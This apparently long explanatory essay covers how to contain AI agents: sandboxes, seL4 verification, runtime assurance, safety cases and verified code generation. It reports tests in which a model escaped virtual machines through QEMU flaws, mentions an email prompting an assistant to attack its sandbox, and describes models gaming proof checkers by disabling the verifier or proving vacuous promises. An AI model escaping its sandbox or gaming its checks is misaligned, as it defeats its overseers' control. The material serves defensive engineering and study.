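Virtual machines may not contain capable agents. The security company Trail of Bits had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber try to escape from an ordinary virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the resulting post. Its author had expected the model to escape, and it did so often enough to remove all doubt. The author concludes that standard virtual machines have "too much attack surface" to contain such an agent. Even a virtual display adds code that the agent can attack.

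Commenters on Schneier's blog report that some of the flaws were in QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, and that one was in a feature needed only for versions of Windows from the early 2000s. They also quote Trail of Bits' account of trying the model against Firecracker, a virtual machine program with far fewer features. The model could freeze the whole machine but didn't escape, though Trail of Bits says it might have escaped with more time.

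The comparison supports choosing a boundary with little code. However, the test used a cybersecurity model that was trying to escape. An assistant that reads invoices would not normally attack its sandbox, although an email from a stranger could prompt it to.

The number of attempts matters as well as the skill behind them. If each run has an independent chance *q* of getting past the boundary, the chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is

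1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose *q* is one in 100,000. Over 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed, the chance of at least one escape would be about 76%. An invoice assistant that handles forty invoices on each of 250 working days makes 10,000 runs a year, which gives a chance of about 10%. These figures assume that runs are independent, but real runs aren't. If the agent can't reach any flaw, extra attempts achieve nothing. Agents that can communicate also don't each have to search for a flaw once one of them has found it.

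When attempts become cheaper, more attackers can afford to search for flaws. If a flaw takes 1,000 attempts to find and each costs €10,000 of a specialist's time, the search costs €10 million. At €20 per attempt, it costs €20,000, which an ordinary criminal group could afford. These prices are illustrative, but a boundary can become less safe in this way without any change to its code.

James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, sees this as a reason to improve sandboxes. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he says his group published a paper in 2025 on new software and hardware to make escapes harder, when some people still dismissed the threat as science fiction. He also wants outsiders to be able to examine the companies' defences, because more people looking for problems will find more of them.

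### The same search for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. They have some advantages, since they can search a program before releasing it, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. OpenAI and Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, which helps the maintainers of important open-source software find and fix weaknesses. The Linux flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber used to freeze the Firecracker machine already have fixes. A QEMU maintainer responded to the flaw in the old Windows feature by linking to a patch and suggesting that the feature be retired. Removing unused code also eliminates any undiscovered flaws in it.

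Cryptography offers an encouraging comparison. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its Claude Mythos model had found. Green explains that one roughly halved the security, measured in bits, of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme not yet in use. The other slightly improved an old attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher since 2001, but did not break the full cipher. In a passage Willison quotes, Green argues that searching for attacks this way could, in the best case, give people real confidence in the designs that survive.

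Sandboxes will probably benefit less than ciphers from defenders searching for flaws. A cipher is short and stays the same for decades, whereas an operating system changes every week, and each change can introduce new flaws. The more code a boundary contains and the faster it changes, the harder it is for defenders to finish searching before someone else does. This favours very small boundaries, including kernels small enough for engineers to verify mathematically.

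A fix protects only the computers that receive it, as OpenAI's missing Linux fix showed. The accounts department could install updates automatically and open each attachment in a small virtual machine without network access. Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can run and starting each run in a clean environment. Both measures leave an agent less time to find a flaw, and a clean environment prevents it from continuing where an earlier run stopped.

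## What can be proved about a system that contains an agent?

Engineers have mathematically verified one small kernel, seL4. Their work shows how much effort a proof takes, what it covers and what it leaves open, although the seL4 proof does not cover language models.

### The seL4 proof

Testing checks a program on some inputs, whereas a formal proof shows that a statement about the program holds for every input. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presented such a proof for a microkernel, a kernel that leaves jobs such as running the network card to ordinary programs. The microkernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

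The team proved *functional correctness*, which means that the kernel always does what its specification says and nothing else. They described the kernel at three levels:

1. The abstract specification says what each request to the kernel does, but not how.
2. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures.
3. The C program is what actually runs.

They then proved that the second level *refines* the first and that the third refines the second, meaning that each level allows everything the next one can do. The C program therefore never does anything the abstract specification rules out. An engineer can use the specification, which is a third as long as the C code, to study many questions about the kernel.

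People wrote the seL4 proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 23 for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest for tools and methods, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Most of the work on the first refinement went into *invariants*, statements that remain true whatever the kernel does. One invariant is that a reference to an object always points to an object of the right type.

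Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest. Verification revealed another 144. Many were simple mistakes, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or created a security vulnerability.

The developers of seL4 say that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. They are judging their own product, but they also report defects in unverified parts, such as the boot code and the multicore versions.

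### What the proof takes for granted

A proof about software starts from assumptions about everything underneath it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including these:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | A cosmic ray changes a value in memory |
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct | The kernel restores the wrong values when it returns to a program |
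| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel properly | The kernel begins in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| Devices that write directly to memory behave | A faulty network card overwrites the kernel |
| For secrecy only, the model includes every channel | A program infers a secret from how long something takes |

In 2009 the list also included the compiler. An automatic tool now checks the compiler's output on some processors, which removes that assumption there.

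The proof also needs work whenever the kernel changes. Klein and colleagues spent less than a week adapting it to a new request that combined existing ones. Verifying a set of larger features, including interrupts, took one and a half to two person-years. By 2024 the project had over a million lines of proof (Lewis 2024, *multikernel roadmap*).

### Running an agent on a verified kernel

Klein and colleagues made no assumptions about the programs that run on the kernel, so their proof covers all possible behaviour by those programs, "benign, buggy, or malicious". An agent is also a program, so the kernel's guarantees hold even if nobody has verified the model.

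Further proofs show that, in some configurations, the kernel stops one program from changing another's data or learning its secrets without permission. seL4 grants permissions through capabilities, the references that Hardy recommended after the Tymshare incident. The company could run the invoice assistant and the payment program as separate components and give only the payment program a capability for the connection to the bank. If an administrator sets this up correctly and the assumptions hold, the model's output cannot alter the list of approvals.

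The payment program would still be unverified. If a bug makes it pay a bill twice, the kernel will correctly deliver both requests. Anjana Rajan writes more generally, in a keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), that every component may behave as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable.

### Why a large model is harder to verify

Researchers have proved useful things about small neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) studied networks for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units that are either on or off for a given input, which allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The paper's method rules out most patterns without examining them one by one. However, the paper also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case. Qwen3-235B, the model that answered the question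 about Richard Feynman, is much larger than these networks, with about 235 billion learned numbers.

A neural network's structure, as well as its size, makes it hard to verify. The proof for seL4 divides the kernel into functions and states what must be true before and after each one runs. A neural network has layers, but nobody wrote down what each unit is supposed to do, so there are no natural places to divide the proof. Further training can also change billions of the network's numbers at once, whereas a programmer can change one function and leave the rest of the kernel alone.

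The other obstacle is deciding what to prove. The aircraft networks take five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. One requirement was that when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "no alert needed" must stay within a fixed limit. A computer can check a requirement like that, but it can't check "pay valid invoices" until someone has defined a valid invoice for every email a supplier might write.

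A proof that small changes to an email's wording don't change the assistant's decision wouldn't show that the decision follows the email's meaning. "Please pay" and "please don't pay" differ by one word but ask for opposite things, while "kindly settle" shares no words with "please pay" and asks for the same thing. Bensalem and colleagues note that existing methods can certify a model against limited changes to its tokens but don't capture whether two plans mean the same thing.

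Some statements about large models are easy to prove. For example, the assistant's model will always choose a token from its vocabulary, and the harness will always stop it after a set number of tokens, but these facts are of little use to the accounts department.

### Two agents and a $100,000 budget

Sterling avoids the problem by proving things about the code that acts on a model's outputs. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes an architecture called Agentic Redux, in which several agents each see part of a system's records and propose changes to them. Only a component called the meta-agent can make a change. Despite its name, the meta-agent is ordinary code that works through a checklist:

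1. It calculates what the records would look like after the proposed change.
2. It checks the new records against each of the system's invariants in turn.
3. If they all hold, it makes the change.
4. If one fails, it leaves the records alone and either refuses the proposal or passes it to a person.
5. In every case, it adds one entry to a log.

The *ontology* in the title is a structured description of the things, processes and rules in a field of work. A human expert writes it, and a language model then derives the agents' roles and the invariants from it. Sterling suggests that the expert check the invariants by walking through a typical case from beginning to end.

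Sterling's introductory example has a budget of $100,000. Agent A may spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B may spend $60,000 or nothing. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but together they come to $105,000. If each agent sees only its own records, both can make their purchases.

| | No meta-agent | A proposes first | B proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's $45,000 | Spent | Approved | Refused, as the total would be $105,000 |
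| B's $60,000 | Spent | Refused, as the total would be $105,000 | Approved |
| Total spent | $105,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| Budget left | −$5,000 | $55,000 | $40,000 |

Database engineers call this failure *write skew*, and many databases can prevent it by treating simultaneous changes as if they had happened one after another. The company could also split the budget in advance, with $45,000 for A and $55,000 for B. That would prevent overspending without a meta-agent, but B could never make its purchase, even if A bought nothing.

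The meta-agent enforces the spending limit but doesn't judge which purchase is better. If A proposes buying office chairs and B proposes repairing the heating, the meta-agent approves the chairs instead of the repair whenever A's proposal arrives first.

Sterling designed the architecture for a less tidy set of rules, those under which Arizona's public health insurance pays for drug tests. The insurance covers up to three detailed tests in 90 days for a patient who has abstained for more than 90 days, and one every seven days for a patient who has abstained for 30 days or less. In Sterling's example, David is in the first group and has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a simpler test detects opioids, so his clinic orders another detailed test the same day. The insurance won't pay for it, because the opioid result has moved David into the second group and his last detailed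 test was only three days earlier. An agent that bills from last week's records would approve the claim, but a component that also sees the new result would not.

### What the theorems cover

Sterling's main theorem is that if the records satisfy every invariant at the start, they always will. Each step preserves the invariants, because a refusal leaves the records unchanged and an approval happens only after the meta-agent has checked the new records. A second theorem is that the log gains exactly one accurate entry per decision and that nothing later alters that entry.

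The main theorem follows almost directly from the design, but it is useful because its proof treats everything the models produce as an arbitrary sequence of answers. The theorem therefore holds even if a model hallucinates or obeys instructions in a stranger's email.

Sterling's theorems are about a mathematical description of the system, so they apply to the running software only if it matches that description. Klein and colleagues, by contrast, carried their proof down to the C code. Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends a separate layer to watch for behaviour that the design should prevent. Sterling also reports that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and that earlier versions contained errors.

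The abstract goes too far when it says that the system's runs are "guaranteed to be correct". They satisfy the invariants, which is weaker in several ways:

- A system that refuses every proposal satisfies both theorems. Like the execution monitors that Schneider analysed, the meta-agent can prevent bad changes but can't make good ones happen.
- The invariants apply to the records, which may be wrong. In another of Sterling's examples, agents manage the disclosure of software flaws, and one rule depends on whether the maker has released a fix. If the harness records a fix that doesn't exist, the meta-agent can approve publication too early.
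- Sterling suggests that a single agent can enforce an invariant that concerns only its own part of the records. But the proof has the meta-agent check every invariant. A developer who followed the suggestion would lose the guarantee for the rules left to agents.

People can also override the invariants. Suppose a director approves both purchases and total spending reaches $105,000. The main theorem no longer applies, because the records now break a rule. The meta-agent's checklist tests all the records after each proposed change, so it would reject even a corrected phone number until somebody raised the budget or recovered $5,000. A developer could avoid this by having the director raise the budget before approving the purchases.

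### A verified fallback

The meta-agent can refuse a proposal and leave everything as it was. A controller for an aircraft doesn't have that option, because the aircraft keeps moving. Lui Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, described a design called Simplex for such cases. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has verified;
- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified;
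- a switch that hands control to the simple one while it can still keep the system safe.

Engineers call this *runtime assurance*. Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has verified a slow sorting method but not a fast one. She can run the fast method first and then the slow one on the result. The slow method finishes in a single pass if the list is already in order, and otherwise moves any misplaced items to the right places.

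The switch has to act early enough for the robot to stop. Suppose a delivery robot travels at no more than 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs up to v²/2a = 0.5 metres to stop. If the switch checks the path every tenth of a second, the robot may travel another 0.1 metres before braking starts. The switch must hand over control when an obstacle is still at least 0.6 metres away, and more if the obstacle can move towards the robot. The engineers can calculate this distance without knowing why the complex controller is heading for the obstacle.

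For the invoice assistant, the simple controller could hold a bill and send it to the staff. This works only before the payment goes out, and it can break a different rule. If the bill is due today and the accountant is on holiday, holding it makes the payment late. The company would have to decide which failure is worse before it could call the fallback safe.

### Three layers for a care robot

Bensalem and colleagues want to combine several layers of checks, each with a measured probability of success. In their care-robot example, a caregiver asks the robot to visit three rooms, check whether the residents have had enough to drink, and leave them alone during rest periods.

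| Layer | When it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | Reject a plan to take a running camera through a bathroom |
| Operational | After it observes its surroundings | Skip Room 15, where a medical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Continuously while it moves | Stop when a resident steps into the corridor |

An *assume-guarantee contract* connects the layers. Each layer promises something on condition that the layer before it kept its own promise. The functional layer, for instance, promises to avoid collisions if the operational layer has kept the robot out of places it isn't certified for. The chance that all three promises hold is

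P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given O and U)

where U, O and F stand for the three layers keeping their promises. The formula is always true, because it is just the chain rule of probability. The hard part is finding the numbers. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical methods for independent trials don't apply, and the engineers have to measure again whenever someone replaces the model. Bensalem and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

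The figures in the worked example are invented but plausible. With 95%, 94% and 96% for the three factors, the robot is safe 85.7% of the time. An exact calculation of the same probability, based on how often the layers fail together, gives 82.6%. Both results can't be right, so the figures are inconsistent. The example shows how the method works but is not evidence about any robot.

The paper's claim that safety requires at least three layers is also weaker than it sounds, because Bensalem and colleagues count a single component that performs all three checks as three hidden layers. Auditors can examine separate layers one at a time, which is a good reason to want them, but a single component could in principle make the same decisions.

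### Why safeguards can't simply be multiplied

The robot's layers check different things, so all of them must work. Other safeguards are backups for one another, and only one has to work. Suppose three reviewers each look for forged invoices, and each misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a forgery is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 forgeries, 10 would get through. But if all three miss the same forgeries, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and 1,000 get through.

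Even a partial overlap does most of the damage. Suppose 5% of forgeries are good enough to fool everyone. Each reviewer also misses about 5.3% of the others, independently, which makes 10% altogether. The share that gets past all three is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 501 forgeries out of 10,000. That is 50 times as many as the independent estimate, and nearly all of them are the good forgeries. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly help.

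Overlapping mistakes have the opposite effect on the robot. Suppose its layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time:

| How the failures overlap | Robot safe, when all three layers must work | Forgeries missed, when one reviewer is enough |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 77.0% | 0% |
| They are independent | 78.7% | 0.1% |
| They coincide as much as possible | 90.0% | 10% |

When the robot's failures coincide, they affect fewer of its trips. An engineer therefore has to know which kind of arrangement she has before she can tell whether assuming that failures are independent underestimates or overestimates the system's reliability.

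Checks that use the same model are likely to fail together. Bensalem and colleagues note that one misleading prompt could defeat every layer that relies on the model. They suggest using different models, but warn that leading models are trained on much of the same data. They have more confidence in a check that doesn't use a language model, such as one based on the physics of the robot's arm. The company could similarly have one model examine the invoice and ordinary code compare the account number with the records. The code could then catch a wrong account number even if the model missed the forgery.

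### Guaranteed safe AI

A larger proposal tries to extend proofs from a program's records to its effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call for three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

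For the invoice assistant, the world model would cover suppliers, deliveries, the bank and the staff. The specification might require the chance of a payment for goods that never arrived to stay below 1 in 10,000 in any year. The verifier would have to derive that bound from the world model and the assistant's design. It might not need to examine the neural network, because it could rely on a checked plan or a verified fallback.

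In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replies that proofs are about symbols and can't by themselves guarantee anything about the physical world. For the dangers that worry people most, he doubts that anyone can build an accurate enough model or collect the measurements it would need. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body far more detailed than any that exists.

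The chance of harm is at most the chance of harm if the world model is right, plus the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Suppose the certificate for the assistant guarantees a risk below 0.01%, but there is a 2% chance that the model omits something important, such as a warehouse clerk who signs for missing deliveries. The total risk could then be as high as 2.01%. Nearly all of that comes from possible errors in the model, so improving the model could reduce it far more than improving the proof.

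Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to a world model. They allow the guarantees to be probabilistic and the models to include their own uncertainty. A model can also be conservative without being detailed. For example, the robot's braking calculation needs only its top speed and its weakest braking, and it remains valid if the robot is slower.

The history of seL4 partly supports each side. The verified code has apparently gone more than 15 years without a functional correctness defect, which is hard to explain unless the proof is very valuable. But the developers found small defects where Dickson would expect them, in the things they had assumed, including the behaviour of the hardware.

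His objection is strongest for biology and human behaviour, and weakest where what matters is itself a record. A bank balance is a number in a computer, so a proof about the payment program is nearly a proof about the company's money. But whether the paper arrived is a physical fact that someone in the warehouse has to check.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme funds languages for writing world models and specifications, tools for checking proofs, and trials on tasks such as running electricity grids. The most informative test would compare the failure rate a certificate allows with the rate engineers observe on a real grid. If failures stayed within the limit for years, Dickson's doubts would carry less weight for systems of that kind. If failures exceeded the limit, their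 causes would show which parts of the world model were missing.

### The difficulty of specifying harm

Proofs also depend on someone having written down the right requirement. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof can't show that the kernel's specification describes what users expect. This limitation is manageable for a kernel, because engineers wrote the specification for other engineers and can test whether it suits them. A requirement for an agent, such as "do no harm", is much harder to state precisely.

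Defining harm as leaving someone worse off than if the assistant had done nothing can misclassify ordinary business transactions. Ordering paper from one supplier could count as harm because its competitor is left without the sale. A late payment would count as harmless because the assistant did nothing, even if the supplier then couldn't pay its staff. Adding exceptions for fair competition and for debts would mean the verifier also needed definitions of "fair" and "debt".

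Rules can also conflict when each looks sensible alone. Two of Sterling's invariants for disclosing software flaws do so as written. One requires a flaw to stay secret until a fix exists or the deadline for one passes, whichever comes first. The other requires secrecy until whichever comes later. If the maker never releases a fix, the first rule permits publication after the deadline, but the second forbids it forever unless the flaw is already public. Because the meta-agent enforces both, it would never tell users about the flaw, and the main theorem would still hold.

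A computer could have found this conflict by searching for a case that one rule allows and the other forbids, but it couldn't have decided which rule the expert meant. That depends on whether users are safer knowing about a flaw that has no fix, which security researchers have debated for decades.

Narrow prohibitions, such as "never pay an account outside the records", are therefore easier to prove than general statements about harm, but they leave out most of what could go wrong.

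### How a safety case differs from a proof

Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have long combined different kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A proof can be part of the argument, along with tests, records of past use and expert judgement.

Suppose the company wants to claim that the assistant will make no more than four wrong payments a year in 10,000. Its safety case might contain three supporting claims:

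| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger can't redirect a payment | A proof about the kernel and tests of the payment program | An employee may enter a wrong account in the records |
| The assistant rarely misreads a bill | 300 different bills, all read correctly | The test is too small |
| Staff catch bills for missing goods | An audit of last year's deliveries | Staff may check less once the assistant arrives |

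The second row doesn't support the main claim. At 95% confidence, 300 correct bills rule out only error rates of 1% or more, so there could still be almost 100 errors a year. To show a rate below four in 10,000 by testing alone, the company would need about 7,500 correct bills in a row. It could test more bills, rely on the comparison with purchase orders, or make a weaker claim. Setting out the argument reveals this gap, which the proof about the kernel would not.

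*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make that an advanced AI system is safe. The developer might argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, or that it would behave well even if it could cause one. Formal proofs fit most naturally into the argument about controls, because engineers can verify a control without understanding the model.

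A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but people have to judge whether a safety case is convincing, and they may want to be convinced. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. The company would therefore do better to have its safety case reviewed by someone who gains nothing from approving the assistant, and to ask that reviewer to look for payments the assistant would get wrong.

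## What happens when models write or replace the software themselves?

The payment program, the policy checks and the workflows described so far are ordinary code, and models now write some code of this kind. If a model writes the payment program once, the company can test it, store it and run it every day with the same behaviour. A model can also replace the program and work out what to do as each bill arrives, but then the company has no finished program to test.

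### How much code models write

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) cites an older figure from Google, that AI created over 30% of its software in early 2025. The paper calls this *vibe coding*, which means describing a program in everyday language and letting a model write it.

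Both companies sell models, so they have a reason to publish high figures. The figures also don't show how much of the code an engineer read before the company used it, or who made the decisions. For example, a model may write 200 lines after an engineer has worked out exactly what the code should do.

### What Hans thinks programmers are losing

Hans admits that he doesn't understand every layer beneath his own code. But if he suspects a fault in the Java compiler, he can read its source, ask one of its developers or pay someone to investigate. Once someone fixes the fault, it usually stays fixed. He has none of these options with a model, because in his view not even its builders understand it.

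The lack of a contract he complains about affects only the step from the English request to the generated code. If the company asks a model for a payment program in Java, Java still has a specification and the compiler still translates the program deterministically.

Requests to human programmers have never come with such a contract either. Two programmers given the instruction "pay valid bills on time" will write different programs. But a programmer can usually explain a choice afterwards, and colleagues can hold her to the explanation. Hans's concern is most serious when a model writes the program and nobody reads it.

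Writing down the missing contract and checking each program against it would help more than making the model deterministic, which wouldn't supply that contract. An automatic tool does a similar check on the output of seL4's compiler for some processors.

### How a model can supply its own proof

Suppose the company wants a function that decides how much to pay on a bill. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it might look like this, with amounts in cents:

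```
method AmountToPay(billed: int, ordered: int) returns (paid: int)
  requires billed >= 0 && ordered >= 0
  ensures paid == billed || paid == 0
  ensures paid > 0 ==> billed == ordered
{
  if billed == ordered { paid := billed; } else { paid := 0; }
}
```

The line beginning with "requires" states the function's assumptions. The lines beginning with "ensures" specify that it must pay either the whole bill or nothing, and that it may pay only if the bill matches the order. Dafny turns the "ensures" lines into logical formulas, and a program called a solver tries to prove that they hold for every pair of amounts.

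The solver can handle this example without help, but it needs help with most programs. If a function adds up forty bills in a loop, the solver needs an invariant, such as "the total so far is the sum of the bills read so far". *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that proofs and invariants are hard for people to find but easy for a machine to check, so a language model can serve as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates".

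Bursuc and colleagues use the name *vericoding* for having a model write both the code and the proof from a formal specification. Their procedure is simple:

1. The model receives the specification with gaps where the code and proof belong.
2. It fills the gaps.
3. Ordinary code rejects answers that cheat, for example by switching off the verifier or replacing a promise with one that is always true.
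4. The verifier checks the rest.
5. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all.

The company has to trust the proof checker but not the model, since a bad proof fails the check. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, the checker is a small program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) that examines every step. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) notes that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone. When Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, passes a program, it relies on a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus.

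### Results by language

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models in 2025 on more than 2,000 tasks in each language:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Summaries usually quote the higher figures. A company could achieve them in practice, because the verifier shows which of the nine answers is acceptable, but the company would have to pay for all nine. Bursuc and colleagues think Verus is harder than Dafny partly because proofs must deal with the limited size of numbers in real computers. They suggest models did badly in Lean because the models had trained mostly on mathematical proofs.

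Later results depend heavily on how much help the model gets. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks using newer models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 24.6%. GPT-5 had solved about 22.5% of the same groups of tasks the year before, so the newer model on its own was hardly better.

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, instead built a large search around a model. Their system, EasyProver, lets an agent start other agents to try different lines of proof, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 of them. It proved or disproved the statement in each of the 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of Lean problems also included in the 2025 benchmark. This result isn't directly comparable with the 2025 results, because those models also had to write the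 code and a disproof didn't count.

Given 30 minutes for each, the same system proved only 52.7% of 2,000 statements about Rust programs that Ganguly and colleagues had translated into Lean. Such programs can produce numbers too large to store or read past the end of a list, and a proof has to rule out these failures. Some of the unproved statements may also be false, since the researchers deliberately generated some that should fail.

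*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 92.7% of 782 Dafny programs that already had code and needed only the supporting proof. Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 89% on the same set in 2025. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) applied a ten-step procedure to more than thirty published algorithms, some of them difficult, but still relied on people when the approach had to change.

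### A proof of almost nothing

The function for paying bills has a flaw that its proof doesn't reveal. If a model replaced everything between the braces with "paid := 0", Dafny would still accept the function. Paying nothing satisfies both promises, but the suppliers would never get their money. The specification lacks a third promise:

```
  ensures billed == ordered ==> paid == billed
```

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much such proofs establish. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs using another team's published method, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of its answers to a standard set of programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted answers contained no "ensures" line, so Dafny had checked, for instance, that the programs would finish, but not that they gave the right results. The examples in the method's prompt had no such lines, so the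 model was following its instructions.

Only 1.9% of the accepted answers had a promise that referred to a separately written specification. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because a promise can be useful without referring to one, as those in the payment function are. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge this.

They also tested their own system, which always ties the proof to a specification. Even so, 11% of its verified programs in one set and 15% in another failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were correct, these programs met their specifications but not the original requirements.

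Models are worse at writing specifications than at writing code. In a smaller version of *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, GPT-5.5 had one attempt per problem. It wrote working code for 97% of the problems, an adequate specification for 57%, and a valid proof for 14.67%. It produced all three together for 6.33%. The agents in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* had up to 40 rounds of checking and revision, so single-attempt scores probably understate what a developer could get by letting a model check and revise its work.

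### What people still have to specify

As proofs get easier to produce, errors in specifications account for more of the remaining risk. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that verification tools check a program against its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification is what anyone wanted. seL4's developers conceded the same difficulty about their kernel, and it gets much worse with requirements such as avoiding harm.

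People can test a specification as they would a program. VeriContest does this by turning the promises into a small program and running it on both right and wrong answers. An accountant could supply such answers without learning Dafny. She might say that paying €0 on a €1,840 bill that matches its order is wrong. The original two promises would allow that payment, which would show that they are too weak.

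The model that writes the proof also shouldn't be able to change what it has to prove. In Ganguly and colleagues' system, one agent writes each statement and another tries to prove it but can change only the proof. A separate check rejects any proof with a missing step or an unauthorised assumption.

Proofs therefore resolve part of Hans's objection. With a good specification, generated code does have a contract, and code that breaks it has a bug in the usual sense. But most software has no formal specification, and proving that a program meets its contract doesn't necessarily help anyone understand how the program works.

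### The bitter lesson for software

A more radical view is that models will make much of this software unnecessary. It draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat systems built around human knowledge of a subject. For example, chess programs with hand-written strategic rules lost to programs that searched far more positions.

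Some engineers extend this argument to business software. A purchasing system might require an order, an approval, a matching invoice and a payment, always in that sequence. They argue that programmers imposed much of this structure because code couldn't work without it, and that a sufficiently capable agent wouldn't need it. The argument has some force because fixed workflows become more complicated as exceptions accumulate.

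But chess programmers wrote their rules to help a program find good moves, while a database rule that every payment must refer to an existing supplier is meant to make any other payment impossible. Even a model that obeyed this rule 99.9% of the time would be a poor replacement for the database, because it would sometimes allow the payments the rule is meant to prevent. The bitter lesson is therefore much more convincing for code that helps a model work than for code that restricts it.

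*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole proof tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, and got better results than specialised systems whose designers had fixed the procedure for finding proofs. The agent replaced that procedure, but each proof still had to pass the checks of Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

### When the model "eats the stack"

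In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026), Patel, Jha and other researchers from Berkeley and Stanford tested the argument on agents that answer questions about data. They compared OpenAI's general Codex agent with systems that people had designed specifically for databases, running both with three models released between early 2025 and mid-2026.

With the oldest model, o3, the specialised system was more accurate than the general agent on one of the two benchmarks. The general agent was clearly better on both with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the benchmark that spreads data over several databases, the general agent's accuracy was more than 35 percentage points higher with GPT-5.6 Sol than with o3, and it needed about a quarter as many steps per question.

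Over 60% of the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the task or the data, such as using the wrong table. The invoice assistant might make a similar mistake if the "total" column in the company's records excluded tax and nobody had told it. Better reasoning does little to prevent such mistakes when the necessary information isn't available.

Patel and colleagues tried to supply such facts in advance. The agent studied 12 sample questions and wrote itself short instructions, at a cost of $1.09. With these, its accuracy on 42 other questions rose by 19 percentage points, or about eight more correct answers. A much longer set of notes about the databases' structure cost $9.60 and slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers want future databases to store and update such knowledge.

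The comparison has some weaknesses. The full code of one specialised system was not public, so Patel and colleagues rebuilt it without several of its components. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify its own errors. More importantly for control, they measured correct answers but didn't count forbidden actions. The general agent's model took over the planning, but ordinary databases still stored the data and ran the queries.

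Davis (2026) is sceptical of the paper's research plans in his review, *The Humanoid Lesson*. He thinks agents lack the same knowledge that new employees have always lacked, and that companies should share it with both in the same way. At MongoDB, a database company, the code and its documentation never matched until engineers kept both in Git, a system for tracking changes to files, and updated them together.

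His advice is practical, and the experiment with the $1.09 instructions suggests that a simple text file can help a lot. He goes further, writing that he isn't convinced AI "will leave any software on its plate". His own remedy, Git, counts against this because it is conventional software. People rely on it to keep an exact history, which would be much less useful if a model reconstructed it each time someone asked.

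### An operating system without applications

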